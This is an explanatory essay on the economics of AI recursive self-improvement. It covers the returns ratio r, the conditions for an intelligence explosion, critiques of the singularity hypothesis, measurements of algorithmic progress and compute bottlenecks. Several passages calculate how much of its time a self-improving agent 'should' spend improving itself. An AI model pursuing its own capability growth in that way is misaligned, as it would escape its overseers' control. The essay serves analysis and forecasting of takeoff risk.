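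Yudkowsky calls the case where k is slightly above 1 "intelligence combustion". In this scenario, AI systems would join a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what it produces. No single system would contribute much, and growth would speed up gradually. The economist Robin Hanson forecasts that the economy will eventually take between a month and a year to double.

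If k is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of far more servers, becomes able to design molecular factories, and uses them to build faster processors. Yudkowsky argues for this case on the grounds that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

The speed of growth depends on timing as well as k. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, activity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

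Yudkowsky set aside the possibility that an agent might not want to improve as fast as it can. He thought it would be possible, though difficult, to design such an agent, but he first wanted to know how fast an agent could improve if it tried its hardest. His three cases therefore describe how much an agent can grow when its drive to improve is at its maximum.

### The condition for acceleration

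Economists can now put the same question more exactly, using the idea production function. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that a fixed amount of computing power C does the work of CA researchers. If AI systems do all the research, CA takes the place of the number of researchers, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

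The ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.25. After efficiency doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 1.74 times as many researchers. The agent now has twice as many, so growth speeds up. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.5 and keeping the same growth rate takes four times as many researchers. The agent still has only twice as many, so growth slows.

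The table starts from A = 1 and sets δC<sup>λ</sup> to 1. The times are in arbitrary units, which could be years or months.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to 1,000 | Time to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 61 | 1,998 |

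Progress doesn't have to slow down just because each doubling takes more research than the last, as the first row shows. The differences between the rows start small but grow. After one doubling, the slowest case is only about a quarter behind the fastest, but it takes more than 250 times as long to reach a million.

Higher values of λ make the acceleration more obvious. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, in which each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then the growth rate is more than ten times its starting value.

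One of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out the rising difficulty of ideas (β). Suppose engineers double the speed of computers in 18 months, then start running on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe the figures, but he did think research would go much faster if researchers could speed up their own thinking. If β is 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues' data imply for chips, and λ is 1, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the last, and the total rises only to 42 months. A more serious omission is the time needed to build chip factories, which faster thinking may do little to shorten.

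The condition assumes that the agent puts a constant share of its computing power into research. The size of that share affects the speed of progress but not r. If an agent with a λ of 0.5 uses only half its copies for research, it grows at 71 per cent of the full rate, and growth still accelerates if r is above 1. But the agent's drive to improve itself can weaken as it improves, and if its research share falls fast enough, growth won't accelerate even with r above 1. In the first row of the table, an agent that cut its share by 13 per cent with every doubling would grow at a constant rate, and one that cut it faster would slow down.

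The same ratio is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, so past research includes examples both above and below the threshold.

### Slower growth without a plateau

When r is below 1, efficiency rises as a power of time, with the exponent 1/(β − λ). In the last row of the table the exponent is 2, and A = (1 + t/2)<sup>2</sup>. The growth rate falls from 100 per cent per time unit at the start to 2 per cent after 98 units. But A keeps rising by more in each time unit than in the one before, gaining 1.25 in the first, 1.75 in the second and 2.25 in the third.

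In Chalmers's example, by contrast, gains keep halving, so their total has a ceiling, and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) warns that AI systems might face the same kind of limit. No value of β in Jones's equation produces such a ceiling. Ord points out that this is because the equation makes difficulty rise in the same proportion with every doubling, and that more flexible equations easily produce ceilings. The lack of a plateau is therefore an assumption about research, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI at very high levels.

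If it does hold, an agent with a distant deadline should keep improving for much of its time. Under the stopping rule for a deadline, the best share of time to spend on improvement approaches 1/(1 + β − λ) as the horizon gets longer. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, that is two thirds. An agent with 100 time units should improve for 66 of them, even though its growth rate falls to about 3 per cent by the time it stops. If improving doesn't make the agent a better researcher, the share is only 1/(1 + β), or one half here.

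| λ | β | r | Long-run share with feedback | Long-run share without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 3.4 (US economy) | 0.3 | 29% | 23% |
| 1 | 7.2 (corn) | 0.14 | 14% | 12% |

Feedback therefore gives an agent more reason to improve itself, even when the feedback is too weak to make growth accelerate. The effect is small where ideas get harder to find very quickly. Feedback also matters for an agent that has endless work and discounts later results. At a discount rate of 5 per cent per time unit, the agent in the top row should improve itself for 38 units with feedback and 19 without.

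When r is above 1, an agent with a deadline should spend almost all its time on improvement. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, an agent with a deadline of 5 time units should improve for 4.4 of them, and one with a deadline of 9 should improve for 8.9. An agent with endless work, like the owner of the EverBetter Wine, always has a reason to wait, because its growth rate never falls to its discount rate unless something outside the equation slows its growth.

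### Why the length of the loop matters

For any r above 1, the equation sends efficiency to infinity at a finite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. In the first row of the doubling table, that date is time 10. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something has to interrupt such growth before that date, but the equation could still describe a long stretch of progress before then.

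Ord showed that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. At each level of A, the time needed for the next small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed of progress. Adding up these times over every level gives the time needed to reach infinity. Growth has an asymptote if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. For example, if the speed of progress is A<sup>2</sup>, A goes from 1 to infinity in one time unit.

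If self-improvement runs at a rate of A × log(A), A never reaches infinity in finite time. An agent that starts at A = 10 reaches 100 after 0.69 time units, 10,000 after another 0.69 and 100 million after another 0.69, so the number of zeros doubles each time. Progress might follow this pattern if A counts AI researchers and each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number by learning from the others. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, because ideas getting even slightly harder to find could easily break the pattern.

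Such growth becomes much more likely once the model allows for delays. Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, make and test each change before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". It may be seconds for a change to the software around an AI model, months for a better training method, and decades for a new kind of chip-making machine.

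If every round of self-improvement takes six months, an agent can complete only 20 in ten years, and 20 finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large they are. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds have to shorten towards zero fast enough to keep their total time finite. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year, and a gain of one unit of capability per round is enough to produce an asymptote. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

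Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The quickest loops change only a small part of an AI system, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless slower loops change the rest. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over research and shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, then flatten near some ceiling. This would still be a huge change. If AI made research ten times faster, with no acceleration after that, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

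A fixed generation time also makes the stopping rule simple. If each trip around the loop doubles an agent's capability and the agent can't work in the meantime, another trip is worthwhile only if the time left is more than twice the generation time. If the generation time is six months, the agent should stop improving itself when it has less than a year left. If each trip adds only 10 per cent, it should stop when it has less than five and a half years left.

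*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the strength of the feedback from capability to research separately from its delay. Its reproduction number compares how much a gain in capability helps later research with how much harder research becomes. Small gains build on themselves if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below. The delay doesn't affect this threshold, but it limits how fast gains can compound. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to feed back into research, the effect of a small extra gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year. More money and staff can bring growth closer to that limit, but raising the limit requires a shorter delay or stronger feedback.

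In Burtsev's simulations, research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current approach, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. Without feedback, the simulated AI takes 72 years to get from a stand-in for human-level ability to one for superintelligence. Feedback too weak to sustain itself cuts this to 53 years, and the strongest feedback tested cuts it to less than six months. Burtsev chose most of the values for illustration, so these times aren't forecasts. The results do suggest that temporary acceleration can cover most of the gap between the two levels, and that feedback can save many years without becoming self-sustaining.

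A curve can also go to infinity without anything strange happening in the world. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops making mistakes. If an agent's only goal were to do one job without mistakes, at any speed, it would have no reason to improve further once its capability, by this measure, became infinite.

### The case against a singularity

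Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds that of humans, causing a fundamental break in history. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and his main objections are about growth.

One of them is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. AI researchers may learn faster and remember more than people, but he thinks they will also run out of easy ideas, because this is "a feature of problems, not agents". He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

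The feedback condition answers part of this objection. Thorstad is describing a positive β, and he acknowledges that his claim concerns the results of a fixed amount of research. The decline in those results compounds, but so does a self-improving AI's research labour. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, ten doublings of efficiency make research hard enough that the agent needs 256 times as many researchers to maintain its growth rate, but they also give it 1,024 times as many. To rule out acceleration, Thorstad would have to show that β is larger than λ.

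Thorstad makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that growth would accelerate if capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly replies that effort on chips rose 18-fold, but for chips alone the correction is small. Under Bostrom's assumptions, progress is proportional to A<sup>2</sup> once the system does its own research. A β of 0.2 lowers this to A<sup>1.8</sup>, so growth still accelerates.

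Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware is harder to answer. The condition assumes that doubling efficiency doubles useful research labour. If doubling efficiency raises that labour by only about 40 per cent, growth accelerates only when r is above 2. If useful labour rises only with the logarithm of efficiency, as in the intelligence fizzle, any positive β eventually slows growth.

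Critics and defenders disagree about how much an extra copy of an AI would contribute. In an online discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author that defends the hypothesis, one critic objected that two copies of an AI aren't like two researchers with different ideas and training. The co-author replied with the example of duplicating Ava, a talented engineer, and argued that her copies could retrain and have new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for less and less able people. The critic agreed that a few more Avas would be nearly as good as new colleagues, but expected a company staffed entirely by them to share all her blind spots. If the critic is right, λ falls as the number of copies grows. In the first row of the doubling table, a fall in λ from 0.5 to 0.4 would end the acceleration.

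The number of copies may also be the wrong measure. Ord notes that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model with a stricter test, in which efficiency and capability must each pass a separate threshold and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

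The condition doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Experiments may be such a bottleneck in research, since they use computing power that clever researchers can't easily replace. In that case, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), growth would accelerate without limit only if β were below zero, meaning that ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. The paper describes this as fairly implausible.

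Even if r is above 1 today, it may not stay there. Thorstad emphasises that the hypothesis requires fast growth to last while intelligence increases by orders of magnitude, and that evidence from one period can't establish this. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. A curve's whole course determines whether it has an asymptote, so measurements over a limited range are only weak evidence either way. Davidson and his co-author reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

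Thorstad's best example of growth that didn't last is the human population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth and found that it predicted an infinite population in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed largely because people came to want fewer children, even though better farming and medicine had made it easier to raise them. An AI system with an r above 1 could likewise stop growing because it had no use for more capability.

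## What do measurements say about the returns to AI software research?

Most central estimates of the returns ratio r for AI software lie between 0.8 and 2, far below the ratio for computer chips. The range spans 1, the threshold above which a closed loop accelerates, and nearly all of these estimates have error ranges that include 1.

As with chips, researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. If efficiency doubles every eight months and the research team doubles every ten, then in 40 months efficiency doubles five times and the team four times, so r is 1.25. Dividing the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples gives the same ratio. On this scale, a threefold gain in a year is a rate of 1.10 and a doubling is 0.69.

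### Less computing power for the same score

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that AI achieves the same performance with less computing power. Researchers usually measure it by choosing a test score and tracking how the computing power needed to train a model to that score falls over time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects several such measurements. Training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Over much shorter periods, it doubled every four to six months in language translation and every 25 days in the video game Dota.

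The standard figure for language models long came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to 231 systems released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold a year.

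The number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips depends on how much computing power a finished model uses to do its work, so training efficiency isn't quite the right measure for the acceleration condition. Developers rarely publish how much computing power their models use, but they do publish prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and stronger competition. When they compared only openly available models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, a gain of about threefold a year remained.

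They also found that the price of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. A developer that always uses its newest model for research therefore may not be able to run more copies on the same chips, although each copy is more capable.

### Why the estimates differ so much

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho compared published estimates of software progress in AI training. The central estimates run from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and their error ranges span 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

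Yearly gains in training efficiency are hard to estimate, one reason being that very few models with known training compute reach the same score. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that gain to a full year gives an implausible 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million-fold.

Statistical models make better use of the data but need assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Ho now calls this clearly false, and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for it could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same capability. Over the period studied,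 improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, but the computing power needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold when the gains of particular developers and models are included. Counting only shared improvements can therefore give a much lower rate of progress for the same models.

Most estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress, and much of that data now comes from other models. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took only 3 per cent as much computing power to train, not counting the training of BERT itself. An AI system could use this technique to make many copies of itself that need less computing power, but the technique doesn't by itself raise the highest level the system can reach.

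### Progress that needs bigger computers

The most serious problem is that some improvements help only large models. The 2024 paper had considered this possibility and found its effect negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by training old and new designs at several sizes. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

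The researchers extended these curves to the largest models of 2023 and could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352-fold and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7-fold, and both gains grow with scale. Everything else they included contributed about 2.6-fold. For small models, they put the total at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that hardware would gain in ten years under Moore's law.

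These totals are uncertain because the experiments used tiny models and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The researchers also didn't test better data or the extra training that turns a language model into a reasoning system. But if the totals are roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from running two discoveries on ever larger computers.

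*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two equations to show why this matters. The usual assumption is that capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. An extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while A is below T. Suppose A and T are both 100, and research raises A to 1,000. Under the first equation, capability rises tenfold, but under the second it doesn't rise until the developer gets more chips.

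The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

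### The published values of r

Research input is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, began by counting published papers in each field, as earlier work had done. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used chess programs, which have a long series of ratings, but for most other fields researchers have only an average rate of progress. The ranges in the table come from different statistical methods, so their widths aren't strictly comparable.

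| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1–4 |

Eth and Davidson started from earlier estimates of r for individual fields, including 1.4 for computer vision, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, they divided a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which gives about 4. They then allowed for gains not included in these figures, such as better ways of using a finished model and entirely new abilities. Each might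 double r, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. They then cut their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing.

These differences in r greatly affect the speed of progress. Suppose AI systems do all the research, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, would take 21 months if r is 0.83, six months if it is 1.26 and three and a half months if it is 1.89.

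They matter much less for the drive of an agent with a distant deadline. When λ is 1 and r is below 1, the agent should spend a share r of its time on improvement in the long run. That is 83 per cent for the chess estimate and half for the bottom of Eth and Davidson's lower range, compared with nearly all its time if r is above 1. If r were 0.83, an agent that has endless work and discounts later results at 5 per cent a year would eventually stop improving itself. But if its efficiency tripled every year at first, it would stop only after about 93 years, unless it reached some other limit sooner.

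### Two conditions instead of one

These estimates treat AI research as a single kind of work, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

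Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61 for research tasks. At that value, extra work on some tasks only partly makes up for too little work on others. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises total research capacity to only about six times what the human team could do alone. If AI can do nine tenths of them, the limit is about 370 times.

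A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. In this model, it requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency does, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability does, the same amount of AI labour has to be spread over more tasks.

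The efficiency returns are r, measured where possible by the computing power needed to run AI instead of the power needed to train it. Tadepalli combined four growth rates:

- 1.17 a year from the prices of open models, which gets half the weight
- 0.99 from Ho's 2024 paper on language models
- 0.92 from computer vision
- 0.09 from the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale

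The weighted average is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of about 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023.

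To estimate from horizons how much research AI could do, Tadepalli needed to know how much work consists of long tasks. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI do about 60 per cent of the work that had been out of reach. If people still had to do 10 per cent of research work, one doubling would cut that to about 4 per cent. Horizons have grown partly because training runs have become larger, and that growth in size wouldn't continue with a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to better software.

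The resulting capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research input raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about elevenfold. A twofold rise would be enough to sustain acceleration. The 95 per cent interval is 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns.

The estimate of capability returns stays high if either of two doubtful assumptions is changed, but not if both are. Only 15 of the 96 tasks used to estimate the distribution take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5. Including tasks of one to four hours in the fit would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, as would assuming that no research task can make up for another at all. Making both changes would lower them to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring.

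### Why 49 per cent isn't a probability

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of the draws, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. In another 37 per cent only the capability condition held, so when a draw failed to meet both conditions, it was usually the efficiency condition that failed.

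Tadepalli stresses that 49 per cent is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose and how he weighted the sources, and much of the evidence comes from past AI development. The efficiency condition would have held in roughly three quarters of the draws if he had used only the estimate from prices, and in almost none if he had used only the part of progress that doesn't depend on scale. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

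The draws are more useful for showing which measurement matters most, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Learning its true value would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but they did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest growth.

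### Whose research counts?

Headcount at a few companies is a poor measure of research input, because companies also use ideas developed elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the Transformer, which uses residual connections, a technique that came largely from work on computer vision. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year, but OpenAI also draws on academic research, which probably grew more slowly. Counting that research would lower the measured growth of input and raise r. Including the computing power used in research would lower r, because companies' spending on it grew even faster than their staff. Combining Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's staff and computing gives an r of about 0.96, half their estimate for language models from published papers.

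The table divides four rates of efficiency growth by three rates of input growth, all from the sources above.

| Efficiency growth | Staff across the AI sector (up 23% a year) | Staff at leading companies (2.4-fold) | Staff and computing (3.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on scale (9% a year) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's average (2.5-fold) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Prices of open models (3.2-fold) | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
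| Ho's best guess for training (10-fold) | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The first column is probably too high, since most people in the sector don't work on the most advanced models. The top row is probably too low, because it leaves out the gains from inventing the Transformer. The four values in the middle of the table use the more plausible measures, but even they range from 0.8 to 1.4.

The periods don't match either. Tadepalli's staff figures begin in late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and the other efficiency estimates cover about a decade. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives r only if both have been steady for some time. Suppose a research team grows by 20 per cent a year for decades and then doubles in one year. Its cumulative research rises by only about a quarter that year. Because r depends on cumulative research, using the jump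 in headcount would make r look much too low.

Short records also make it hard to separate λ from β. Ho and Whitfill report that some earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. They consider this unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

### From past trends to a closed loop

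Even a perfect estimate of r would describe a period when human researchers worked with a rapidly growing stock of chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips would stay fixed and the number of AI researchers might grow a thousandfold within a few years. Charles Jones designed the underlying equation for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

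Taken literally, the equation allows almost instant progress if enough researchers work at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a report published by Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

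A fixed stock of chips could also make ideas run out faster. Eth and Davidson point out that with each new generation of computers, researchers found easy improvements that worked only at the new scale. Without new chips, AI researchers would be left with the harder ideas. In any case, r must fall towards zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

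Ho weighs these points against evidence that software progress is faster than the 2024 paper estimated. The faster rate raises r, but the dependence on larger training runs lowers it. Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but would still put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year at about 15 per cent.

Ho and Whitfill think better statistics on past progress will add little. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful improvements each team finds. The most relevant version would test those improvements on the largest models, which only a few companies could afford to do.

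## How far do computing power and experiments limit self-improvement?

Developers need computing power to test a new training method, and much more to train a better model with it. An AI system with a fixed stock of chips could therefore have millions of virtual researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. Whether this shortage would stop progress from accelerating depends on how well careful thinking can replace experiments.

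### What ten times the computing power buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A loss of 1 means that its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, a number called its perplexity.

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. One of the best known comes from experiments for DeepMind's Chinchilla model of 2022. In Epoch AI's 2024 re-analysis of those experiments, the formula is:

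loss = 1.82 + 482/N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085/D<sup>0.366</sup>

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. If the developer balances N and D well, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

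| Computing power, compared with Chinchilla | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 0.046 |

Reducing the loss by about 0.05 takes ten times the computing power. Reducing it by the same amount again takes a further 50-fold increase, and a third reduction of that size would bring the loss down to its floor, which no finite amount of computing can do.

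A small drop in loss can still matter a lot. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on private computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. This means perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. These figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's because OpenAI measures loss on that private code.

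Loss also doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, but doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

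Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that a jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, that increase takes about three years. Suppose an agent can't work while it waits for such a jump. By the earlier rule for a fixed generation time, it needs more than six years left for the wait to increase its total output if the jump would double its yearly output, and more than 33 years if the jump would add only 10 per cent.

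### Ideas that need testing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats computing power as several separate inputs, because developers use it to run AI researchers, test ideas and train the final model. A shortage of any one could hold back progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how the first two depend on each other. Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is only useful if researchers come up with experiments worth running.

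The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace experiments. In the table, labour and experiments matter equally at first. AI then multiplies the labour while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Each figure is the number of times larger the total research effort becomes.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 |
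| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is above 1, better thinking can largely make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress. At 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles the research effort.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the middle case, where σ is 1. In that case, a company has to speed up its researchers about ninefold to find improvements three times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates an even larger gap, with engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speeding up AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent. This is partly because progress also depends on experiments, and partly because engineering is only part of research labour and better algorithms are only part of AI progress.

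The condition for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns ratio r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts for less, so r has to be higher. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. There, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is near the top of the range for most central estimates. If σ is below 1, lasting acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find.

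An agent's drive to improve depends much less on σ than its growth does. An agent with a distant deadline, a λ of 1 and an r of 1.26, one of the estimates for computer vision, should spend nearly all its time on improvement if σ is above 1. The share is about 80 per cent in Greenblatt's model, and still 56 per cent if σ is below 1. A shortage of experiments could therefore end the acceleration and still leave the agent spending more than half its time on improving itself.

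### Two models with opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

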